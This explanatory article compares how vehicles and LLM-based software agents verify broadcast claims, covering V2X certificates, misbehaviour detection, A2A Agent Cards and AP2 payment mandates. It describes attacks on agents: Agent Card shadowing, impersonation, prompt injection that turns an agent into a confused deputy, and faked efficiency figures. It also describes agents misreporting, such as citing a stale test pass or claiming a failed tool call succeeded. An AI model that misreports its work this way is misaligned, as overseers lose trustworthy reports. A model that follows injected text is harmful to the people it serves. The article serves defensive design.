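# Trusting context claims that one AI agent broadcasts to others

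## What a context claim is and how it can mislead

A context claim is a statement that an automated agent sends about its own situation or surroundings so that others will treat it differently, such as that an emergency vehicle is coming, a child is in the road, or a job cannot wait. Vehicles broadcast these claims by radio to other vehicles and to traffic lights. Software agents, which are programs in which a large language model reads messages and decides what to do next, send them to one another when they divide up work. The sender is the agent that makes the claim, and the receiver is the agent that decides whether to act on it.

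For example, an ambulance approaching a junction sends the traffic-light controller a signal request message by radio. Mobilidata's *SREM*, part of the technical documentation for connected traffic lights in Flanders, lists the message's contents: the junction and approach lane, the vehicle's position, heading and speed, and a code for its role (6 for emergency, 1 for public transport). A vehicle that is still some way off must add its expected arrival time at the stop line. The controller replies with a status message indicating whether it will act, and the vehicle cancels the request once it has crossed the line. Iteris' *PS03*, a catalogue entry on signal pre-emption for emergency vehicles, describes systems that respond to such requests by clearing the queue at the junction and holding back conflicting traffic. In the United States, SAE International's *Minimum Requirements to Support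 Traffic Signal Priority and Preemption* (2025) sets out a common national interface for these requests, and the U.S. Department of Transportation has released seven days of real requests from three junctions in Orem, Utah.

Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, describes one agent asking another to refund $120 on order 81 and assuring it that a named person has approved refunds of up to $200 for that order. The paying agent has only this assurance to rely on.

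Neither the junction nor the payments agent can observe the fact that matters. A controller with a camera might recognise an ambulance, but it could not tell whether a patient is waiting for it, and the payments agent had no part in any approval. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built this limitation into their experiments, which they illustrate with a $100 expense claim. They set each task twice, with identical messages but a different hidden record, so that the claim was true in one version and false in the other. Since the paying agent received the same inputs both times, it could not tell the two versions apart, however capable it was.

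An agent that refused every claim could not be deceived by one, but it would lose the large benefits of acting on true claims, such as getting the ambulance there sooner or getting the customer the money. The sender, however, gains from being believed whether or not the claim is true. A commuter who could send the ambulance's message would get the same green light.

### Four kinds of claim

Context claims come in four kinds, and what separates them for a receiver is who, apart from the sender, could confirm them.

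| Kind | On the road | Between software agents | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | "I am an ambulance" | "I act for the finance department" | An issuer of credentials |
| Event | "There is a crash ahead" | "A person approved this refund" | Other observers, or a record the sender does not control |
| Need | "A vulnerable person is here" | "The customer I act for is a child" | Observers in part, an issuer in part |
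| Urgency | "My journey matters more than yours" | "Run my job first" | Mostly nobody but the sender |

A role changes slowly and somebody usually grants it, so the body that grants it can also vouch for it. For example, a health service knows which vehicles are its ambulances. But a vehicle's role as an ambulance doesn't prove that it is currently on a call, which is an event.

Events leave traces that can be used to check a claim. Other cars pass the crash, a roadside camera may have it in view, and the person who supposedly approved the refund can be asked or can log the approval. But the first report of a crash around a bend is the most useful one, and nobody can corroborate it yet.

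Some claims about a person's needs are easier to check than others. ETSI (2020), the European telecommunications standards body, completed a set of standards that includes an awareness message for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists. A camera can confirm that a pedestrian is there but not that the pedestrian is deaf, though a disability registry might confirm that. If the phone sending the message is lying on a bus seat, there may be no evidence of this outside the phone itself.

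Urgency is the hardest of the four kinds of claim to check. It is a comparison, and only the sender knows how much a delay would harm it. Some of it can be turned into another kind of claim. For example, when a dispatcher has graded a patient's condition, the grading is an event with a record. But outsiders usually can't check the rest.

The designers of the road systems appear to have noticed this, because they mostly avoid asking the sender how urgent its journey is. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Triggering Conditions and Data Quality Special Vehicle Warning* (2026), a specification from an association of vehicle makers and suppliers, has an emergency vehicle begin its warning when the crew switches on the light bar. The message then carries a quality value of 1 for the light bar alone, 2 if the siren is also on, 3 for the light bar and higher speed, or 4 for all three. That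 value grades the evidence that the vehicle is on a mission, not how ill the patient is. The message format also has a field for emergency priority, but the specification marks it as not required. In Flanders the signal request includes an importance level, but Mobilidata has the road authority define the value, which can differ for each traffic light. Both systems still depend on a switch that the crew controls.

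### The messages, and what a signature proves

V2X (vehicle-to-everything) refers to radio messages among vehicles, roadside equipment and other road users. Three European message types carry most of the claims discussed here, and *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) briefly defines them. The status message (Cooperative Awareness Message, or CAM) reports the sender's own position, speed and heading. The hazard message (Decentralized Environmental Notification Message, or DENM) reports an event such as an accident. The shared-perception message (Collective Perception Message, or CPM) reports objects that the sender's sensors have detected, including vehicles and pedestrians that the receiver may be unable to see. North American vehicles use a Basic Safety Message, which serves roughly the same purpose as the first two.

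The nearest equivalent between software agents is Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol through which agents find each other and hand over tasks. Google launched it in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back the protocol, and Huawei uses it between its phone assistant and the agents inside other apps. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. The card is itself a context claim, and Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, class it as an unverified self-description.

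Under the V2X standards, a sender digitally signs every message. Software agents can sign their messages too, and A2A allows a signed Agent Card, but many agents exchange unsigned messages. A signature is a short string that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key produced the message and that nobody has altered it since. A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuing authority, that ties a public key to a vehicle or an organisation and to some of its attributes, such as vehicle type. A V2X sender attaches its signature and certificate to each message, so a car can check a message from a stranger without any further exchange.

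This keeps out outsiders, who have a radio but no valid key. It does much less to stop insiders, who have valid credentials but transmit false content. In *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems*, van der Heijden, Dietzel and colleagues (2018) explain why insiders are to be expected. Cars last a long time and their owners have physical access to them, so somebody will extract keys from an old radio unit. Manufacturers can lock the key inside tamper-resistant hardware, but ordinary software outside it still composes the messages, and the hardware signs doctored and genuine messages alike because it cannot tell them apart. An attacker who cannot tamper with the software can still interfere with the sensors that feed it.

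The same gap exists for software agents. Ghosh writes that an agent that lies and signs with its own key "signs its own lie". Requiring more signatures makes a false claim harder to produce but doesn't remove the gap. Zhu and colleagues consider a rule under which two of three designated approvers must sign. One compromised approver can't produce a valid proof of approval alone, but two can, even if the true record contradicts it. Zhu and colleagues also separate the easily confused jobs of relaying a claim, approving a payment, and carrying it out, so an agent that relays an approval need not have the authority to grant one.

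### Ways a claim can mislead

Spoofing means making a claim under a false identity or role, or about something that does not exist. Van der Heijden and colleagues describe a driver whose car falsely warns the vehicles ahead about a traffic jam. Some of them take another route, which leaves the driver an emptier road. Others slow down as they approach the supposed jam and may cause a real one. Among software agents, Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reports an attack called shadowing, in which the attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that work meant for the trusted agent goes to the attacker. If the card is signed, the client can detect the change, but it must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. Simpler impersonation may not need a card. According to *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language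 Models* (2026), messages between agents typically carry no cryptographic authentication. Agents often identify one another by conversational context and role descriptions instead, which an attacker who can insert a message can imitate.

Exaggeration means overstating something real. A bus exaggerates if it is two minutes late but asks for priority as though it were ten minutes late. So does an agent with a modest skill whose card advertises expertise, a tactic that Hu and Rong list among the weaknesses of self-description. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) notes that when a system picks agents by their efficiency figures, an attacker can fake the figures to become the preferred choice. Exaggeration is harder to catch than spoofing because some of the evidence supports it. The bus in the first example is real, has a valid certificate, and is late.

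Strategic signalling is choosing what to say or leave out for its effect on the receiver, and every word of it may be true. For example, a car might report a real queue on the road its owner would like to keep clear, but not mention a longer queue on the alternative. Similarly, a software agent's code might pass its tests, then fail them after the agent changes it, and the agent might report the earlier pass. Ghosh calls this stale evidence. It is a problem for any system that relies on records, because the record of the pass is authentic and the sender has chosen not to show the later record that would correct the impression.

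Many false claims are honest errors by the sender. A satellite-navigation error can make a car broadcast the wrong position. A language model can report that a failed tool call succeeded, or claim an ability it lacks. Such errors can do the same damage as lies. In one scenario that Gaber and colleagues describe, a leading car transmits a false speed and the car behind brakes too late. The collision would be the same whether the false speed came from a saboteur or a faulty sensor.

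A sender can also be hijacked by text it reads. Language-model agents take in web pages, emails and the output of other programs, and an attacker can plant instructions in any of them (prompt injection). *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses an older security term, "confused deputy", for an agent that such text leads to use its legitimate authority for an attacker's goal. The agent's identity is also genuine. A roughly similar attack on a car feeds false readings into its internal network, and the car's own radio unit signs and broadcasts them as usual.

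A liar with valid credentials, a broken sensor and a hijacked agent can all produce the same correctly signed false message, so the receiver cannot tell them apart from the message alone. For that reason, van der Heijden and colleagues count both faulty and malicious senders as misbehaving, and judge a message by whether it matches the world. This is sensible when a receiver has half a second to decide whether to brake, but less satisfactory afterwards, because each cause needs a different remedy. A fine may discourage an owner who chose to exaggerate, but it will not repair a faulty navigation unit, and it would punish the owner of a hijacked agent, who was also a victim.

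The harm can also spread beyond the first receiver. In a traffic simulation by Gaber and colleagues, a vehicle reacted to a falsified message and then sent out an accurate report of its own new movement, which caused another vehicle to react. Ghosh makes a similar point about chains of software agents, where a false claim accepted at one step becomes a premise for every agent after it.

### Four views of what a receiver should do

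Hu and Rong compared six mechanisms through which agents might come to trust each other, from credentials to financial deposits, and concluded that none is enough alone. Most proposals for roads and for software fall under four views, which differ in where they place the burden.

- Authorise the sender: let an agent make a given claim only if an issuer has granted it permission to do so, for instance through fields in its certificate.
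- Check the content: compare the claim with sensors, records and other senders, a practice that V2X engineers call misbehaviour detection.
- Change the incentives: start from what the sender gains by lying, as economists do in the cheap-talk model of messages that cost nothing and bind no one, and make the lie unprofitable.
- Limit what a claim can do: accept that some false claims will get through, and restrict what any one of them can set in motion.

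## First view: let only authorised senders make the claim

Long before vehicles carried certificates, traffic lights responded to requests from vehicles they could not identify. In the older optical systems, an ambulance has a lamp that flashes at a set rate, and a detector near the signal turns the light green when it picks up the flashes. In the basic version, the flash contains no identity or secret, so any lamp that flashes at the right rate works, and private drivers could buy one.

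In 2005 the US Congress made it a crime to knowingly sell a "traffic signal preemption transmitter" to someone who does not qualify, or for an unqualified person to use one without authority. Under section 39 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, the seller faces up to a year in prison and the user up to six months. The definition includes any mechanism that can change a signal's timing or sequence, so it covers radio as well as light. People qualify if they act for a public agency, or for a company with legal authority to provide services such as fire protection, emergency medicine, public transport or road maintenance. In Arizona, even possessing an emitter without authorisation is a misdemeanour, according to LawForKids, a legal-information site for young people.

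Such laws deter some people, but they take effect only after someone catches the driver, and by then the light has turned green. The federal definition is also coarse, since bus drivers and paramedics qualify equally. V2X standards bodies built the idea of a list of qualified users into the messages, so that a traffic light or car can reject an unqualified sender immediately.

### The case for deciding in advance

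Two vehicles approaching each other at 100 km/h each will pass a little over five seconds after they are 300 metres apart. If the first radio message gets through at that distance, the receiver has no time to question the sender. It has probably never encountered this vehicle before, so it has no history to check, and it will probably never encounter it again. It may also have no network connection.

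A health service can spend weeks working out which vehicles belong to its fleet, and needs to do so only once. A certificate then lets any receiver check the result within milliseconds. The receiver needs only a public key it already holds and a few lines of logic, which are the same in every make of car.

The standards bodies have another good argument, which is that a vehicle's right of way is a matter of law decided by an authority, unlike whether a patient is dying, which someone could observe. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium distinguishes three legal positions. An emergency vehicle has absolute right of way while its emergency signals are on. A prioritised vehicle has some weaker claim on other drivers, as road operators' vehicles do in Austria, and the police can also grant this priority temporarily. A recovery vehicle has no right of way, and its light bar only marks a hazard.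 Since these rights differ between countries, the consortium tells implementers in its specification to check which categories fit the national traffic rules.

This view is strongest for claims about roles, because the issuing authority's decision gives the vehicle its status. No sensor or witness could be a better source.

### One emergency claim, step by step

Suppose a regional ambulance service buys a new vehicle. Its staff register the vehicle's radio unit with an enrolment authority and show that the vehicle belongs to an emergency fleet. The authority issues a long-term credential, which the unit stores but does not broadcast. Officials make most of the scheme's difficult judgements at this stage. If they register the wrong vehicle, every receiver will accept its false claim to be an ambulance.

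The unit then uses its long-term credential to obtain the certificates that it sends with its messages. These pseudonym certificates are short-lived and do not name the vehicle, which protects privacy. Each one lists the applications its holder may use and the particular claims it may sign within each application. The permissions for particular claims are called service-specific permissions (SSP). SAE International's *Service Specific Permissions and Security Guidelines for Connected Vehicle Applications* (2020) advises designers to define them whenever the activities within one application differ in their security impact, belong to different roles or require different capabilities. It also sets out a process for deciding which message fields need this protection, and for adding permissions later when a region extends the application or its functions change.

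In Europe, a vehicle's certificate lists its permissions for status messages as a short string of bits. One bit allows the vehicle to identify itself as an emergency vehicle, another to request the right of way, and a third to request free crossing at a traffic light. An authority can therefore let a vehicle identify itself as an emergency vehicle without letting it request a green light. In an ordinary family car's certificate, all of these bits are zero.

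When a call comes in, the crew switches on the light bar. The software writes a warning with the vehicle's position, speed and heading, and a code for an approaching emergency vehicle. The radio unit signs the message together with the time and place it was produced.

A car ahead receives the warning and checks four things:

- **Signature.** The car confirms that nobody has altered the message, and follows the chain of certificates up to a root authority that it already trusts.
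- **Time.** It compares the time stamp with its own clock. Someone who recorded a real ambulance yesterday cannot replay the recording today.
- **Place.** It compares the stated location with its own. Someone who relays a live message to the other side of town gains nothing.
- **Permission.** It compares the claim with the permissions in the certificate.

If a tampered family car transmits the ambulance code, its message passes the signature, time and place checks but fails the permission check. The receiver discards the message without having to judge whether an ambulance is likely to be on that road.

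The same family car's certificate has to let it report a traffic jam, because any driver can be the first to reach one. A permission check therefore can't stop the driver described earlier who invents a jam to clear the road. Catching that lie requires examining the content of the message, which the second view covers.

### When a licensed vehicle may use its licence

Ambulances also drive back to the depot and go out for fuel, so the CAR 2 CAR rules tie the warning to the light bar. The July 2026 release did not change that rule or the quality scale from 1 to 4.

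The timing rules of the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium make the claim lapse quickly. The vehicle sends an updated warning every 250 milliseconds, during which an ambulance at 100 km/h moves about seven metres. Each warning is valid for two seconds and is addressed to receivers within a kilometre. The updates stop when the crew switches off the light bar. There is no cancellation message, and none is needed because the last warning expires within two seconds. The unit also requests to keep its current certificate while the warning runs, presumably so that receivers see one continuous ambulance rather than several unrelated ones.

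Once the ambulance arrives, a warning that rescue work is in progress replaces the earlier one and covers up to five kilometres. The software detects the arrival when, for example, the vehicle has moved at less than 1.5 metres per second for 30 seconds with the light bar on, or when the crew reports it manually. This warning has its own quality scale, which runs to 6. An open door or an empty driver's seat scores higher than a parking brake alone, and the full 30 seconds at a standstill scores 6.

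These values come from readings inside the vehicle, so they are better evidence than a driver's unsupported word, but they sometimes measure the wrong thing. A crew that parked for lunch and left the light bar on would meet the condition for a quality of 6. A receiver also cannot confirm by radio that the light bar is on. A unit that does not follow the triggering rules is supposed to state a quality of 0, but the unit itself fills in that field. Receivers can enforce the permission in the certificate but not the triggering rules, which apply only to the sender's own software. Compliance with those rules depends on whoever tests and approves that software.

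### Requests for a green light

A request to a traffic light has higher stakes, because granting it takes time from other road users. American engineers distinguish priority from pre-emption. Priority adjusts the normal cycle, for example by holding a green light a few seconds longer for a late bus. Pre-emption interrupts the cycle and is mainly for emergency vehicles.

SAE International's signal-priority report J2945/B, issued in November 2025, covers both. Under its design, a junction first advertises by radio that it accepts such requests, and the vehicle and junction then exchange request and status messages much as in Flanders. The design is meant to let a vehicle equipped in one state make requests in another. With a common message format and mutually trusted certificates, a junction can recognise the role of a fire engine from another county even if the two have never exchanged messages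 before.

The permissions can also distinguish between users whom the federal offence groups together. A bus certificate might allow the bus to request priority but not pre-emption, so a transit operator with valid credentials still could not clear a junction as a fire engine can.

Coverage is still partial in 2026. The common American interface is only about a year old, and Orem's public data come from just three junctions. An ambulance without a radio gets no benefit from the scheme. A silent channel does not mean that no ambulance is near, so drivers still need to listen for sirens and check their mirrors.

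### Signed Agent Cards

The argument from speed is weaker for software agents because they usually have more than five seconds and a network connection. But they also encounter agents they don't know, and their designers have borrowed many of the same mechanisms.

A2A's signed Agent Card is the closest equivalent to the vehicle certificate. The A2A specification makes signing optional but advises clients to verify at least one signature before they trust a card. To sign a card, its publisher first puts the text into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no stray spaces, so that the publisher and the client compute on identical data. The publisher then signs everything on the card except the signature field and attaches the result. The signed text includes the agent's name, description, network addresses and skills, and the credentials it requires from clients. If an attacker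 copies the card and changes the address, the signature no longer matches.

The signature does not cover anything the agent sends afterwards. A2A protects messages in transit with ordinary web encryption and requires the receiving server to authenticate every request, so the server may know which customer's account a message came from. But if the agent adds that the job is urgent or that a manager has approved it, that claim has no signature of its own and no permission attached.

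There is also no agreement on whose signatures count. In V2X, receivers hold a list of root authorities, and all trust in signatures derives from that list. An A2A signature may include a web address, chosen by the signer, where the verifier can fetch the matching public key. An impostor can therefore write a card, sign it with a new key and give an address where it has posted the matching public key, and the signature will verify. A careful client needs its own list of trusted keys, which the specification permits but does not supply.

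Ghumare lists two further gaps in A2A. It has no standard registry of agents, and it doesn't define what skills mean. A skill is a name with some tags and examples, all written by the publisher. Unlike the emergency bit in a vehicle certificate, a tag such as "medical" doesn't show that an authority approved the agent, even if the card's signature is valid. (The text on a card can also contain planted instructions, a danger discussed under the fourth view.) The nearest equivalent to a service-specific permission is an access token with a defined scope, which specifies what its holder may do on a particular server. A2A servers can check these scopes, but each server sets its own rules, so a permission granted by one company is generally not valid at another.

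A2A offers an alternative to taking an agent's word that somebody has approved an action. An agent that needs an approval can pause its task in a state called "authorisation required" and explain what it needs. The credential should then reach it through a separate secure channel, so that the agents in between do not read it. Ghumare adds that entering this state grants nothing by itself, and that an agent must not assume a credential it obtained during one pause covers later messages in the same task. In the refund example at the start, the payments agent could pause to seek the approval directly, instead of relying on the other agent's assurance that it already exists.

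Some current identity drafts would let an agent reveal only the facts on its card that a given partner needs. In the format they build on, an issuer signs a list of digital fingerprints, one for each fact about the agent, and the partner checks that the fingerprints of the revealed facts appear in that list. The agent also signs a fresh message with its own key to show that it has not simply copied another agent's credential. It could then prove that it acts for a certain hospital without disclosing everything else the hospital has certified about it. However, the agent chooses which facts to reveal, so it can still signal strategically by leaving some out.

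### Payment mandates

Knowing a sender's role is not enough for payments, because a merchant wants to know that a particular person agreed to a particular purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an attempt to make that agreement provable. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 as an extension to A2A, and working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, are now continuing to standardise it.

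AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats any agent that runs on a language model as a potential attacker, including the customer's own shopping agent. It therefore takes the approval step away from the model. The customer consents on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary deterministic code, and this produces a signed mandate. A checkout mandate goes to the merchant and covers what the customer is buying. A payment mandate goes to the parties that handle the money and covers the payee, amount and payment method. Both contain a fingerprint of the same merchant-signed basket, so nobody can attach an approval for one basket to the payment for another.

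The protocol has two modes. When the person is present, they see the final basket and approve a closed mandate, which covers that exact purchase. When the person will be away, they approve an open mandate, which sets limits, and the agent later signs the closed mandate with its own key. The open mandate names that key, so another agent cannot use it. In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the user authorises one pair of limited-edition gold trainers from a named shop for at most $200, with a mandate that expires after an hour. The agent finds the pair for $199. The shop checks the item and its own name against the limits, and the payment side checks the amount and the payee.

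This format also lets the agent reveal only some of the signed details, but the rules limit what it can gain by hiding the rest. If the user has approved a list of shops, a shop counts as approved only if the agent reveals that shop's entry, and the check fails if the agent reveals no entries.

The closed mandates have no field for whether a person was present, so a verifier has to work it out from the signatures. If the closed mandate was signed with the user's key, the user approved that basket directly, but if it was signed with the agent's key under an open mandate, the user approved only the limits. A merchant that is unsure whether an order fits those limits can return an error that brings the user back to confirm.

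AP2 accepts two arrangements for the user's signature. In one, the user has their own credential. In the other, as AP2's *Flow Examples* notes, the key that stands in for the user's belongs to the company that provides the agent. In that case the merchant holds an attestation, meaning a record of an event signed by a party other than the agent that cites it. This is much better than the agent's own word, because the model cannot produce the signature by writing a convincing sentence. But the company that supplies the shopping agent may also supply the trusted surface, and if its consent screen is faulty or dishonest, the signature will look the same.

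AP2 does not yet cover the refund case. It defines mandates only for purchases, and in its current version, passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another is out of scope. But the same design would suit refunds well. The approver would sign a limit of $200 for order 81, and the payments agent would check the $120 against it.

The signatures discussed so far leave different things to trust:

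| Signed item | Who signs | What the signature covers | What the receiver must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2X emergency warning | The vehicle's radio unit | The message, with its time and place; the authority's signature on the certificate covers the permission | That the vehicle is really on a call |
| A2A Agent Card | Whoever publishes the card | The card's contents | That the skills are real, and everything in later messages |
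| AP2 closed mandate, person present | The user, or the agent's provider on the user's behalf | The exact basket and payment | If the provider signed, that the user really consented |
| AP2 closed mandate, person absent | The agent, within limits that the user or provider signed | The purchase, and the limits on it | That the agent chose what the user would have wanted |

### An age signal that apps must heed

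California has gone further and required receivers to act on a claim. Its Digital Age Assurance Act, which takes effect in January 2027, concerns the age group of the person using a device, a claim close to "child present". The governor signed amendments to the act on 10 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) reproduces the enacted text.

When someone sets up an account on a phone or computer, the operating system must ask the account holder for the age or birth date of the device's main user. It converts the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and 18 or over. App stores and app developers receive a signal that gives the bracket but not the birth date. A developer must request the signal when a user downloads and launches the app, and must then treat it as the primary indicator of age. The law deems the developer to know the user's age range even if it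 deliberately ignores the signal. The main exception is that a developer with its own clear and convincing information that the signal is wrong must use that information instead. Civil penalties are up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains in *AB 1856* (2026) that the legislature had to choose between unattractive options. Asking users for a birth date is simple, but a child can easily lie. Identity documents are more reliable, but they spread sensitive data across many platforms, and many adolescents have none. Estimating age from faces or behaviour requires extensive data collection and is least accurate near the age boundaries that matter. The Act instead has a parent give the child's age once, on the device, which then shares only the age bracket.

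This signal is an authorised claim in that it comes through an official channel and its recipients have a strong duty to heed it, but it still rests on someone's unverified answer. The law does not require the operating system to check the birth date or the account holder to enter the true one. A teenager who sets up a device alone can probably pass as an adult by typing a different year. Operating systems, stores and developers that make a good-faith effort to comply are not liable if the signal is wrong.

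The incentive to lie is also the reverse of the ambulance case. Commuters would like to pass for emergency vehicles, but few adults want apps to treat them as twelve-year-olds. A signal of "under 13" is therefore fairly believable, and the doubtful one is "18 or over". A receiver that checks only for false claims to special treatment would miss minors posing as adults.

The Act also bars a developer from sharing the signal with a third party for purposes the Act does not require. If a shopping assistant on a child's phone learns the age bracket and then negotiates with a merchant's agent, it generally cannot pass the signal along as proof that the customer is a child, so the merchant's agent has only the assistant's word.

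### Claims that nobody can license

Refusing unauthorised senders means refusing some who are telling the truth. A father driving a badly injured child to hospital has a real emergency, but his car's certificate lacks the emergency bit. Defenders of authorisation accept such refusals because, if private cars could make the claim whenever their drivers judged it true, receivers would have the same problem as the optical detectors. Temporary priority from the police could help in principle, but the father would have to contact them first, and his car would need some way to receive the new permission on the road.

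Other claims are hard to restrict because anyone can qualify to make them. Anyone may be a pedestrian, so a message that warns cars about people on foot can protect all of them only if any phone can send it. An authority could issue the permission to every phone, but then the permission would screen out no false claims, such as one from a phone lying on a bus seat. Restricting it to registered users would prevent some false alarms but leave unregistered pedestrians unprotected. SAE's guidance allows for unrestricted claims, since it lets designers decide which fields need permissions and does not assume that every field does.

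Being in a hurry is even harder to certify. No office knows whether one commuter's interview matters more than another's school run, or whether a company's computing job can wait until morning. Both senders may be telling the truth, and a certificate doesn't help the receiver rank their claims.

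## Second view: check the claim against independent evidence

A driver who reports a traffic jam that doesn't exist passes every check on signatures and permissions. Misbehaviour detection researchers start with cases like this, where the receiver needs evidence about the road itself.

Van der Heijden and colleagues argue that detection has an unusual advantage in vehicle networks because a car can check the position, speed and heading it receives against the laws of motion and the road, neither of which a lying sender controls. A program that guards an office network, by contrast, has to rely on an estimate of its normal traffic.

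ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Pre-standardization study on Misbehavior Detection; Release 2* (2020) likewise treats detection as a necessary addition to certificates. This approach also suits claims that no authority can license, such as a pedestrian's announcement from a phone, because the receiver judges each claim on its evidence.

For software agents, which can also sign their own lies, Ghosh wants each message to carry evidence that somebody other than the sender produced.

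### Five comparisons a car can make

The current European standard, ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026), sorts detectors by what the receiver compares a message with.

| Compared with | A message that would fail | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | A car reports a speed of 400 km/h | A liar can choose a possible value |
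| The sender's earlier messages | A car jumps 15 metres in a fifth of a second | A liar can invent a smooth path |
| A map and nearby objects | Two cars report overlapping positions | At least one is wrong, but which? |
| The receiver's own sensors | Radar finds empty road where a car reports itself | The receiver needs a clear view |
| Messages from other senders | Three cars drive straight through the reported crash | The witnesses may be false too |

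Checks against physical limits need only one message. For a passenger car, ETSI (2020) treats a speed above 70 metres per second (252 km/h) as implausible, and likewise acceleration or braking above 12 m/s² or a turn with a radius under 3.9 metres. Buses, lorries and motorbikes need their own values. A receiver can also check the reported position against the range of the radio. Status messages travel directly from sender to receiver, usually over 100 to 500 metres, so if a car reports itself three kilometres away, something in its message is wrong. These checks take little computation, so a receiver can run them on every message. They catch broken units and careless liars, but occasionally also flag an accurate message, such as one from a sports car travelling above 252 km/h on a German motorway.

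Comparing successive messages makes lying harder, because each new message has to fit the last. One such check flags cars that appear suddenly. A car approaching the receiver should come into radio range hundreds of metres away, so one that first reports itself ten metres ahead is suspicious, although it may have just started its engine in a parking space.

### A ten-metre jump, worked through

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). European rules call for a new status message once the car has moved more than four metres, so it sends about five a second. One message gives the car's position as 100 metres along a straight road, and the next, 0.2 seconds later, gives it as 115 metres.

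The average speed between the two positions is 15 ÷ 0.2 = 75 metres per second, which is already above the limit. The acceleration is much further out. At its reported speed the car would have covered 5 metres, which leaves 10 metres to explain. Constant acceleration *a* over a time *t* adds ½*at*² to the distance, so

*a* = 2 × 10 ÷ 0.2² = 500 m/s²,

more than forty times the limit. A car accelerating at the full 12 m/s² would have gained only 24 centimetres.

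A receiver can't apply the limit without allowing for positioning error. If satellite positioning shifts by half a metre between two readings, the same formula gives 25 m/s², and an honest car fails the check. Status messages therefore state how accurate their values are, and a receiver can widen its limits to match. With an allowance of two metres, the ten-metre jump still fails by a wide margin.

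A dishonest car can also falsify its position gradually, without a sudden jump. Suppose the same car reports that it is braking at 6 m/s² while it actually continues at 25 metres per second. After two seconds, its reported speed has fallen to 13 metres per second and its reported position is 12 metres behind its real one, a larger error than the jump produced. Every message agrees with the one before it, and braking that hard is physically possible.

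*Cooperative misbehavior detection algorithm* (Gambigliani Zoccoli, Trabucco and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called SixPack that works much like this. The attacker reports an emergency stop, keeps driving, and then gradually moves the reported position back to the real one, so that the false path stays consistent with the surrounding traffic. Detectors that examine only the messages therefore find no inconsistency.

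Their remedy is to treat each message as a hypothesis and test it against cameras at traffic lights. These cameras are fixed in place, so engineers can calibrate them precisely, and a city authority controls them. They would show the car still driving during its supposed emergency stop. However, Van der Heijden and colleagues cite an estimate of $3,000 to $5,000 for each roadside unit and report that large-scale deployment was considered unlikely for that reason. Cameras therefore seem realistic at busy junctions but not along every country road.

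### Maps, sensors and neighbours

Two vehicles cannot occupy the same space, so overlapping positions prove that at least one report is wrong, but not which one. Map checks have a similar problem, because a car that appears to be driving across a field may be on a road that opened last month.

A receiver can often use its own sensors to determine whether a claim is true. Radar or a camera can measure another car's position, speed and size. The radio signal also provides some evidence, because its strength falls with distance, its frequency shifts with relative speed, and an array of antennas can estimate its direction. If a car reports that it is ahead but its signal arrives from behind, the report is probably false. Radio waves reflect off buildings and lorries, though, so researchers dispute how accurate these signal measurements are.

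Sensor evidence can arrive too late. *VASP*, a software platform for simulating attacks on vehicle messages, includes an attack in which a ghost car suddenly appears directly in front of the victim. Ansari, Petit and colleagues rate this attack as easy to discover, since the victim soon finds that nothing is there, but potentially very damaging. An automated car that brakes before checking may already have caused a collision behind it by the time it checks.

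An agent may also know that a claim is false but be unable to prove it to others. If a car's messages contradict each other, anyone can repeat the check, because the sender signed both of them. ETSI rates that evidence as fully reliable, but rates sensor evidence as minimally to partly reliable because the accuser could have made up the readings. A driver may be looking at an empty road and still be unable to prove to an authority that the reported car wasn't there.

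Hazard messages need somewhat different checks, since a crash has no trajectory. ETSI suggests looking first at how the sender behaves. A car that reports a traffic jam should be close enough to have seen it and should be slowing down. The driver who invents a jam to clear the road is likely to fail this check, because the car's own status messages show it approaching the supposed queue at 90 km/h. The driver could falsify those messages too, but would then have to keep them consistent with the false jam report.

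Receivers can also compare a warning with local weather data or with the usual traffic at that hour. This works best for ordinary events. A crash on an empty road at three in the morning fits no trend, but drivers need that warning more than most other warnings. ETSI proposes that the system notify a person in the traffic control centre when a set of warnings departs sharply from the trend, so that the person can consider whether the warnings are wrong or the road has changed.

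None of these comparisons reveals much about purpose. A camera can confirm an ambulance's flashing lights, but not that anybody is waiting for it.

### When the receiver cannot look

Suppose a child is about to step out between two parked vans. The vans hide the child from an approaching driver, but a car coming the other way can see the child and broadcasts a shared-perception message. That message could save the child's life. However, the driver's car needs the message mainly because the vans block its view, which also prevents it from checking the message with its own sensors.

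A shared-perception message lists the sender's sensors and their range, the objects they have detected, and the areas they have found empty. *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* (Ansari, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2021) identifies 16 attacks on these messages and rates two as high risk. In one attack, a car whose sensors reach 100 metres claims a range of 200 metres and reports an object 190 metres away. A lone receiver cannot know the true range. In another, the attacker reports free space where there is an object, and the receiver can discover this only once it can see the place itself. False free space is more dangerous than a ghost pedestrian, because it could lead a car to hit a real pedestrian rather than brake needlessly.

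One remedy they suggest, which draws on the first view, is for certificates to list a vehicle's sensing abilities. A receiver could then reject a reported object that the sender's equipment could not have detected. But an object reported within the sender's certified range might still not exist.

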